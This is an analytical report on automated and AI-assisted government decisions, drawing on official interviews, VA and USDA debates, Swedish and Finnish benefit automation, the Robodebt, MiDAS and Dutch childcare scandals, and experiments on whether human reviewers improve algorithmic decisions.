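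One person's view sometimes decides whether an agency uses a tool. An American agency built a tool to score reports of possible child maltreatment, but a director stopped it before anyone used it. According to the manager of the developers, the director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent, and came from a family that child services had once looked into. The director assumed the tool would have counted against them, while the manager believed it would have rated the family as very low risk. Accuracy figures alone might not have resolved this, because the director was asking how the tool would treat a particular kind of family.

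Public trust was the topic the officials knew least about directly. British practitioners passed on what parents had told them. Estonian officials said more automation would depend on whether clients trusted the systems and could use them. While developing AI, most interviewees in the American agencies had little or no contact with the communities they served, and several said they didn't know how to start.

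### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Interviewees' interests may have influenced their answers, whether they favoured AI or doubted it. Officials who decide cases for a living may say the work needs human judgement because they want to keep doing it. One British interviewee, a consultant who had designed an AI drafting tool, argued that bias is easier to monitor in an AI tool than in a person, and that the biggest risk was not using AI. The point about bias is still a good one, because an agency can run the same thousand cases through a tool twice with one detail changed, which it can't do with an official.

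We can partly check what officials say against what their agencies do. If complexity is a real obstacle to automation, we would expect agencies to start with simple decisions for which they have good data. Estonia has largely done that. Its family benefits are mostly automatic for Estonian citizens living in the country, and officials handle cases where a family's details are not in the state's databases.

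Fear of error is less well supported as a reason for keeping AI advisory. Lyu and colleagues heard that councils rarely discuss error rates or near misses when they talk about AI, though an agency seriously worried about mistakes would presumably count them. Interviewees said that councils often buy tools because they are anxious about falling behind. The fear of error may be sincere, but it seems to rest more on stories than on measurement, and a council that doesn't count errors will find it hard to tell when a tool has become good enough.

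### Disagreement among US officials in 2026

The six headings don't include money, although a rule that a person must decide every case works only if there are enough people to do it. American officials argued about this publicly in 2026, after large staff cuts.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has taken the firmest public position on automated decisions. Its Automated Decision Support tool gathers evidence for disability claims and shows claims processors which requirements a veteran has met. According to GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), the department states in its inventory that the tool is not meant to replace trained processors. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told a House committee in April that the AI makes no decisions and will not deny a claim. At another hearing, held on 13 July according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026),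 a VA technology official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

Both parties in Congress liked the principle that a human should always make the decision. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* attributes this position to the subcommittee's Republican chair, and reports that the senior Democrat, Nikki Budzinski, doubted that VA had enough staff left to carry it out. VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and had 600,000 claims pending. Budzinski also said that the tools often produced incorrect information, which made examiners feel like unpaid software testers.

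VA and its critics disagreed about whether decisions on claims were becoming more accurate. Devlin put accuracy at over 94%, the highest in two years, and said the average claim now took 81 days, down from 141. A Democratic member pointed out that the 94% was for single issues within a claim, and that VA got only about 83% of whole claims right. The two figures are compatible, because if a claim raises three issues and each has a 94% chance of being decided correctly, all three will be correct about 83% of the time. VA prefers the figure for single issues because it shows where the problems are, but a veteran waiting for a payment may care more about the figure for whole claims.

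Neither figure isolates the tool's effect. The War Horse, a military news outlet, reported that accuracy had been below VA's target of 98% for more than a decade. Hogan (2026) reported in November, in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that VA employees blamed an automated claims tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. That doesn't strictly contradict Devlin, because a processor who trusts the tool's output can deny a claim when the tool has overlooked a medical record.

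VA's assurances also cover only disability claims. For some survivors' benefits, VA software creates the decision, the award and the letter, and the department was still using it in October 2025, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The inspector general found at least $2.7 million in wrongly approved payments over a year, according to *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026). The department therefore has no general objection to full automation. It also plans to extend Automated Decision Support to more conditions so that a larger share of claims will qualify for automated processing.

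Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), said at a technology conference in Washington on 21 October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. They would have "minimal privileges" and would run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, had a sound process for managing risk, and could monitor the agents continuously.

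Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), defended human involvement at the same event. Phogat compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for what happens.

Rojas and Phogat were talking mainly about computer networks and security, so their disagreement applies only indirectly to benefits or visas. Minimal privileges make sense for an agent that patches servers, because an administrator can restrict which machines it touches. In a benefits office, the privilege that matters most is the authority to grant or refuse a claim. An agency could limit that authority too, for instance by letting software approve straightforward claims and sending every proposed refusal to an official, but it would then need staff to review the refusals.

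Rojas argued that people had become too scarce, not that AI had become accurate enough to work alone. An agency could reach that conclusion as easily with a poor tool as with a good one. Phogat's point about responsibility doesn't help an agency with that shortage, because a department can be fully answerable for its decisions and still have too few people to read them.

### How the British public responds

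Citizens may judge government AI differently from the officials who run it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* with a survey experiment on 1,198 people in the UK. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, but it came from a panel of paid online survey takers.

Each person read three short accounts of government work, one each on tax, welfare benefits and bail, and answered questions after each. Chance determined which of five versions they saw:

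- Officials do the work, as they do now.
- AI does routine work, and the account describes the benefits.
- The same, with a warning that government could become dependent on AI and lose its own skills.
- The same, with a warning that people may not be able to contest the AI's decisions fully.
- The same, with a warning that the AI's workings are opaque and may threaten privacy.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which left them less room to pick out flattering results.

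Trust in government was 3.71 after the favourable account of AI and 3.21 after the account of officials, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The favourable account of AI also made people feel less in control. Agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted the rise in trust but made no prediction about control, so the second result needs repeating more than the first.

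The warnings had much larger effects. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 among people who read about officials to between 5.36 and 5.43 among those who read a warning, an increase of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust fell below its level among people who read about officials, even though the versions with warnings described the same benefits. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. Which warning they read made little difference, and the pattern held for tax, welfare and bail.

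People did not start out hostile. Of those who read about officials doing the work, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI, against 23% of those who read the favourable account of AI. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the favourable account had largely met the demand, though it may also have put some readers off. (The paper gives 45.4% for the share of the first group who felt a lack of control as well, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

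No version of the accounts warned about officials' faults, such as long delays or inconsistent decisions. Describing only AI's faults probably exaggerated the preference for people. The experiment also measured opinions within minutes of participants reading a text. Someone who has received a correct payment in two days, or a wrong refusal that nobody would explain, may feel differently.

The main limitation for choosing between advice and full automation is that no version varied whether an official made the final decision, so the results can't show that people would be happier if one did. Requiring an official to approve each case might not address the three warnings. Staff who approve drafts all day can still lose the skill of writing them, and an official may be no more able than the applicant to see how a model reached its answer.

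A preliminary test with 301 people helps explain the reactions. Those who read that AI decisions might be hard to contest agreed less, by 0.90 points, that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. An agency could try to restore that confidence by offering clear reasons and a quick appeal to a person, whether an official or a computer made the original decision.

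## What fully automated government decisions have shown in practice

Governments have let computers make decisions for decades. In 2019, 13 Swedish agencies issued about 148 million decisions to people and companies, 121 million of them without an official looking at them first, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The oldest of these systems date from the 1970s. Supporters expect automation to give people faster answers, cost less, treat similar cases alike and leave less room for favouritism. The Swedish auditors found good evidence that it had made one large benefit cheaper to run, and weaker evidence of the other gains.

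### What Sweden gained

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency automated parental benefit in January 2014. The system checks whether the parent is insured in Sweden, what they earn, whether they are entitled to the benefit for that child, and whether another benefit covers the same days. It approves applications that pass every check. An audit by Riksrevisionen, the Swedish audit office, found that computers alone made 56% of the 3.3 million decisions in 2019. Running costs were 23% lower than in 2013 and the number of caseworkers had fallen by 19%, even though the agency was handling more applications.

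Automation sped up decisions less than the average times suggest. Fully automated decisions took 3.1 days on average, against 8.3 days for all decisions, but the computer handles only the easy cases, and people decide the difficult ones. The share of parents who got an answer within 30 days is a fairer measure, and it rose from 88% in 2013 to 94% in 2014. Some of that increase may be due to more parents applying online.

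Ten of the 13 agencies told the auditors that automation had led to more equal treatment, and the other three found it hard to say, but nobody had measured it. The tax agency gave the most concrete example. Its local offices used to choose which returns to examine partly from what staff knew about particular people, whereas a central system now applies the same risk criteria to everyone. This gives staff less room to favour or target people they know, although they sometimes skipped checks that the system assigned to them.

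### Which decisions were suitable

The Swedish systems are rule-based, and none of the 13 agencies used AI to make decisions. As in Estonia, such systems work best with clear criteria and reliable data. The tax agency, for example, gets income figures from employers and banks and fills in most of the return before the taxpayer sees it. In 2019, it handled 89.7% of personal returns without an official. High volumes also matter because an agency has to pay to program the rules however often it uses them.

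Sweden also limited automated decisions against applicants. The parental benefit system can't refuse an application, even in part, and passes anything it can't approve to a caseworker. The system for learner drivers' permits approves straightforward applications and dismisses incomplete ones, but leaves refusals on the merits to officials. This protects applicants from wrongful automatic refusals, but the government can still pay out money on wrongful approvals, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did with survivors' benefits.

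Finland's benefits agency, Kela, limits automation to indisputable matters, but some of those decisions are unfavourable. Its computers award child benefit and maternity grants. They also cancel some benefits when a person does not answer a request for information, and deny social assistance when an applicant has not sent bank statements and nothing else in the case requires an official. Each decision states that a computer made it and explains how to appeal.

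A computer can easily check whether a bank statement is missing, but the reason may be harder to establish. The system cannot distinguish an applicant who is in hospital from one who is hiding something. Kela's approach therefore depends on people being able to reopen a decision quickly, which Finnish law lets them do free of charge.

### Errors that nobody was looking for

Automation can also produce errors that neither the agency nor the person affected notices. In 2016, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. The software had applied its rules correctly, but parents had reported wrong information, for instance by claiming benefits for days when they had been at work.

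Caseworkers could not easily make up for this because the agency told them to carry out only the step the system prompted. If they suspected a different error, they were to leave it and trust the system to flag it. By October 2020, more than six years after automating the benefit, the agency still had no permanent random checks.

A later audit, Riksrevisionen's *Fastställande av SGI* (2026), examined the income figure that determines a person's sickness or parental benefit. It found that the agency makes about 9 million decisions on this figure each year. In about 7.5 million of them, a computer reuses an earlier figure after only limited checks. Many applicants confirm the old figure even though their pay has changed. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that this leads to underpayment in around 40,000 cases a year.

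About half a percent of the decisions that reuse a figure contain a discrepancy, usually between 5 and 20%. Few parents would notice a payment 8% too low, and even fewer would appeal. The auditors found the problem by comparing benefit decisions with wage records for a very large number of people. The agency's internal auditors had reported in 2025 that the agency had no documented assessment of this risk and that the most relevant yearly check had ended in 2014.

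The same audit gives little reason to think caseworkers would have done better. The agency reviewed 300 cases in which staff had decided whether an unemployed person could keep an earlier, higher income figure, and found that staff had applied the rules wrongly in 39% of them. Those cases are much harder than the ones the computer handles, so the figures can't be used to rank people against machines, but they show that sending a difficult case to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

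### Plans to go further

Some officials want governments to automate much more. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) proposed using AI agents across ten areas of government work. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. The Living Library's *The Agentic State* describes the aim as systems that can "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human intervention". The authors called their first version a starting point and a shared basis for experiments. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* reports that a second version followed in October 2025, with twelve areas and more than 20 further contributors.

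In January 2025, Abu Dhabi announced a strategy to automate all government processes by 2027. *Clear News* (2026), a February 2026 bulletin in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, reported that Kela, Finland's benefits agency, had automated about 20% of its decisions. Kela was buying a system for almost €600 million that would automate about 80%, leaving out benefits that involve discretion.

The Nordic record supports Kela's plan better than it supports the agentic state, because Kela would extend fixed rules to more benefits. An agent would be most useful in the cases that Swedish systems now hand to caseworkers, where the facts are unclear or the rules need interpreting. The success of simple automation is little evidence of how well an agent would handle those cases.

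### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also applied a fixed rule to large numbers of people. It aimed to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on a calculation called income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income employers had reported to the tax office. The two were hard to compare because benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, while the tax records mostly gave totals for a longer period. Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch would usually seek payslips or ask the employer before claiming a debt. Under the scheme, the department wrote to ask the person to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier,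 it spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

A hypothetical example shows how this created debts that nobody owed. A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, a total of A$26,000, and then loses the job. From January to June the worker has no earnings and lawfully claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

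| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$75 |

Averaging divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and assumes the worker earned A$1,000 in each. The benefit should then have been A$425 lower each fortnight, which is half of A$850. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a supposed debt of A$5,525, although the worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

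The calculation works for someone with the same pay all year. For anyone who claims only in the months when they earn little, the average is always higher than their real income in those months, so the error always counts against them. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation summarising its author's expert report for the later royal commission, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

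Annual income data can be suitable for a rule that sets an annual limit. Kela also uses a computer to propose that students repay aid when they have earned too much, but it compares their income for the year with that kind of limit, so it doesn't have to guess when they earned the money.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was not valid. It later settled a class action and cancelled or repaid the debts.

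The royal commission into the Robodebt scheme reported in July 2023. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, also describes the "unreality" of the savings officials had projected. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included creating a body to monitor automated decisions across government.

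### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it used to find fraud. The agency was under financial pressure at the time. State unemployment reached 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS compared claims with other records, such as wages reported by employers, and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. According to claimants who later sued, it then sent them multiple-choice questions, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

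The system often accused people on the basis of incomplete information because of a major fault in importing data, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Other accusations came from averaging earnings over a whole quarter. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost their job, spreading the money over 13 weeks made it look as though they had earned $400 in every week they claimed benefits.

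The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given wrongly accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished the review the following year. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by a computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. In all, it withdrew about 44,000 accusations of fraud and began refunding more than $20.8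 million.

The agency said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not due, but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an interest in describing its errors that way, and Bridge Michigan has described the claims of the 40,000 people the system flagged as valid. On either account, the fraud findings behind the penalties were wrong. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit, and those affected waited almost nine years for it.

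### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials made many of the most damaging decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits case, which is often cited as a failure of automated decisions. The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The highest-scoring cases went to an official for review, so the model had an advisory role. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials were not told why the model had given a case a high score.

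Staff started other investigations themselves. A fraud team picked out childminding agencies it suspected and stopped payments to the parents who used them, often before anyone had examined each family's circumstances. In 2017, the national ombudsman described one such case, involving 232 families who had used the same agency.

The tax administration then applied a rule that made small mistakes ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove it. If a family with a €10,000 bill received €8,000 in benefit and could show payment of only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, the administration could demand back the entire €8,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

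Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the government has since recognised considerably more. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had used nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including as an indicator in the risk model. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that officials, ministers, legislators and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

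### Separating the causes

The three schemes had different combinations of faults.

| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Averaging did not prove income in any fortnight | Federal officials later disallowed averaging over a quarter | Use of nationality was unlawful; courts upheld full repayment until 2019 |
| Bad data | Often accurate totals, wrongly used | Incomplete records after a fault in importing | Small paperwork errors treated as serious |
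| Reversed burden of proof | People had to find old payslips | Claimants said silence counted against them | Parents had to prove every payment |
| Missing or weak appeals | Individual wins did not stop the scheme | Poor notice made people miss deadlines | Courts sided with the administration |
| No human review | In the online phase | In 40,195 of the reviewed cases | Officials reviewed the flagged cases |

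Reversing the burden of proof caused much of the harm. Any system that compares two sets of records will find mismatches with innocent explanations, such as a late payslip or a misspelt employer's name. These mismatches waste staff time when the agency has to investigate before it acts, but each one can become a debt when the person has to disprove it. The people least able to respond are the most likely to end up with a debt.

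Better data would have helped in Michigan but would have done very little in Australia. The shop worker in the example, the employer and the tax office all agree that the income was A$26,000. A more accurate AI system that followed the same instruction would have produced the same false debt.

Appeals failed in different ways. Some people in Michigan didn't learn of the accusation in time to appeal. In Australia, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. An appeal corrects a faulty rule only if the agency has to apply the result to similar cases, and these rulings cancelled only the debt of the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish them and the department didn't challenge them in a higher court, so the department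 could keep using the same calculation against everyone else.

### Would a person in the loop have prevented the harm?

People often conclude from these scandals that an official should have checked each case. MiDAS allows a rough test of that conclusion, because investigators handled only some of the cases. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer made alone, but only 44% of those that an investigator also handled.

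The lower reversal rate in cases that investigators handled could mean that they prevented many wrongful penalties. The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out any accusation that an investigator had dismissed. Suppose 85 of 100 referred cases were false, the same proportion as among the computer's own findings. If the investigators confirmed all 15 true cases and the reversal rate was 44%, they must have approved about 12 false ones and dismissed the other 73. But the agency did not refer cases at random. If it sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence, the reversal rate would have been lower even if they had approved every case.

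Either way, investigators failed to catch nearly 10,000 false findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains most of them. In 72% of the reversed cases that involved staff, the original finding had come from averaging wages over a quarter. Averaging was the agency's practice at the time, so an investigator who followed it carefully would have confirmed a false accusation.

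In the first year of Australia's Robodebt scheme, before the online system took over, compliance officers worked on the cases and averaged incomes too. One of them, Colleen Taylor, told the head of the department in early 2017 that the scheme was treating people unjustly, but it ran for nearly three more years. In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout.

An official can prevent this kind of harm only with the authority to reject the rule, or at least to demand evidence before applying it. Australia's earlier practice of asking for payslips would have cleared the shop worker, whether an official or a computer requested them. Just adding someone to approve each debt letter probably would not have cleared the worker.

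Human involvement limited the damage by slowing decisions down. Before Robodebt, the department checked roughly 20,000 mismatches a year, while the online system sent out about that many letters in a week. A bad rule applied by hand would still have harmed people, but far fewer of them before lawyers and journalists noticed. An agency could keep some of that protection under full automation by capping the number of decisions a new system may issue until someone has checked the first few thousand.

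### Scandals as a sample

All three schemes are famous because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often automation fails. The 121 million automated decisions made in Sweden in 2019 drew far less attention than any of these scandals, even though all but one of the audited Swedish agencies had found some errors among their automated decisions.

The three schemes also share features that most automated decisions lack. Each looked for people to accuse, demanded money back and acted on events that could be years old. Sweden's parental benefit system does none of this, since it approves applications and leaves the rest to caseworkers. The comparison suggests that what a system is allowed to do to people matters more than whether an official approves each case, but it covers only a handful of schemes, which differ in many other ways.

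Successes are also hard to study. The Swedish agencies could not say how long an average decision had taken before automation, because they had not kept the figures, and nobody had analysed whether treatment had become more equal. Systems that attract little attention may still be working badly. In Sweden, about 40,000 underpayments a year went largely unnoticed until auditors looked for them.

Staff at Sweden's transport agency used to check the quality of a small sample of its fully automated learner's permits. The agency said it stopped in 2018 because the checks had never found an error. That is good evidence that the system worked up to then, but since 2018 the agency has had to rely on drivers or employees to notice and report mistakes.

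## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An official who checks an AI system's output can correct its mistakes but can also overturn correct decisions. Agencies that promise a human in the loop tend to mention only the corrections. To find out whether review improves decisions, an agency has to count both the mistakes corrected and the correct decisions overturned.

### When review reduces errors

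For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone is entitled to a benefit, the effect of review depends on three numbers:

- e, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- c, the share of those errors that reviewers correct
- w, the share of the AI's correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn

The wrong decisions that remain after review are the AI errors that reviewers missed and the correct outputs that they spoiled. The final error rate is therefore:

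e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review it would be e, so review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers correct half of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors and the reviewers fix 50. If they also overturn 5% of the 900 correct outputs, they add 45 new errors, and the final error rate is 9.5%, hardly better than the AI alone. If they overturn only 2%, the rate falls to 6.8%, but if they overturn 6%, it rises to 10.4%, which is worse than the AI alone.

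Reviewers have less room for mistakes as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs they could wrongly change. The table shows the point at which reviewers introduce as many errors as they fix, assuming they still correct half of the AI's errors.

| AI error rate (e) | Share of correct outputs (w) above which review does harm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
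| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |

Reviewers of a very accurate system will probably correct fewer than half of its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites an older research review which found that people accept more wrong advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch only a fifth of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes once they overturn more than about 0.4% of the correct outputs.

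Overturning a correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

The formula weights all errors equally, but an agency might accept several wrongful approvals to avoid one wrongful refusal of a disability payment. It would then have to weight the errors differently. The formula also requires that somebody can establish the right answer, which is feasible for an income test but much harder for a forecast, such as whether a child will come to harm. Where the rule itself is wrong, as in Robodebt, c can be close to zero however carefully people check.

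### How people respond to advice

Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits and hospitals long before agencies began to use learned models. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two kinds of error this bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Other experiments found an opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people stop relying on a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are.

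De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed that studies of automation bias mostly used tasks with a checkable answer, such as diagnosing a fault. Algorithm aversion appeared mostly in forecasts of behaviour, such as how well a student will do. If this carries over to government, officials may trust software that determines eligibility too much and software that predicts reoffending too little.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In three Dutch experiments, participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had.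 Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

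The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The two later experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes. The researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a common name among people of Moroccan descent. Citizens of Dutch descent followed the score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher was called El Amrani and in 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. This evidence is fairly weak because the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and was not significant when the researchers excluded people who had misread the task. The pattern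 did not differ significantly between scores from an algorithm and scores from consultants.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score in 5.0% of cases for El Amrani and 8.3% for a teacher with a Dutch name. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and about a third of them mentioned the scandal unprompted. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. This explanation fits the result for the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, among whom the gap between algorithm and consultants was much smaller and could have been chance. If the explanation is right, the caution may fade as people forget the scandal.

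These experiments can't give values for c or w, because nobody established which teacher should have been let go. A participant who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to follow the score, yet more than three-quarters in every group followed the written evaluation instead. The experiments also showed the conflicting evidence next to the score in one small table, and an official who had to find it in a long file might well behave differently.

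Kahn and colleagues compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries did on a task with right answers. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

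When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, members of the public changed their answer to match it an estimated 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for cadets. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. Both groups responded similarly to AI and human advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser was well tested, but the public responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers.

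West Point teaches cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it in 2025.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but that figure is probably far too high. It seems to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if that answer was already right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, the design would produce about 524 such rounds. The paper analyses 516, so it can't have left out many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI.

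### Judges with and without a risk score

A test with invented cases leaves out most of what officials would know about a real case, and mistakes in it harm nobody. Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed a randomised trial with real defendants. After an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The county introduced the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

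From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The Associated Press (2019) watched a commissioner decide the case of a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée and had missed a court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment's recommendation to release him. One case can't show whether the assessment changed the decision, so the county needed to compare hearings with and without it.

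It is difficult to measure whether the score improved decisions because, when a judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a way to compare judges with and without the score despite this missing information.

In a made-up example, each group has 1,000 hearings. Judges without the score release 700 people on a signature bond, of whom 560 commit no new crime and 140 do. Judges with the score release 710, of whom 575 commit no new crime and 135 do. Nobody knows how many people in each group would commit no new crime if the judges released everyone, but because people are assigned to the groups at random, that number, N, should be about the same in both. Judges without the score require bail unnecessarily in N − 560 cases and judges with it in N − 575,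 which is 15 fewer whatever N is. Judges with the score also make five fewer releases that end in a new crime, so they make 20 fewer errors in total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data from 1,891 real first-arrest cases. Judges who saw the recommendation made decisions that matched it in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% for judges who did not see it, but their decisions were no more accurate.

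No court relied on the score alone, so the researchers had to estimate its accuracy from cases that judges had decided. When a judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the records showed what happened next. When a judge required bail but the score recommended release, the researchers could only work out the best and worst possible results. Even with this uncertainty, they found that always following the score would have led to considerably more unnecessary bail.

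How much that matters depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is. The judges alone were clearly preferable to the score alone if one unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime. Below that threshold, the data did not settle which was better, but the score was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. In a longer preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

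In the trial, having a judge review the score led to better decisions than letting the score decide, at least for someone who cares a good deal about avoiding unnecessary bail. But judges made no better decisions with the score than without it. The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the score would help, and found a small group with high scores and a violence flag. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

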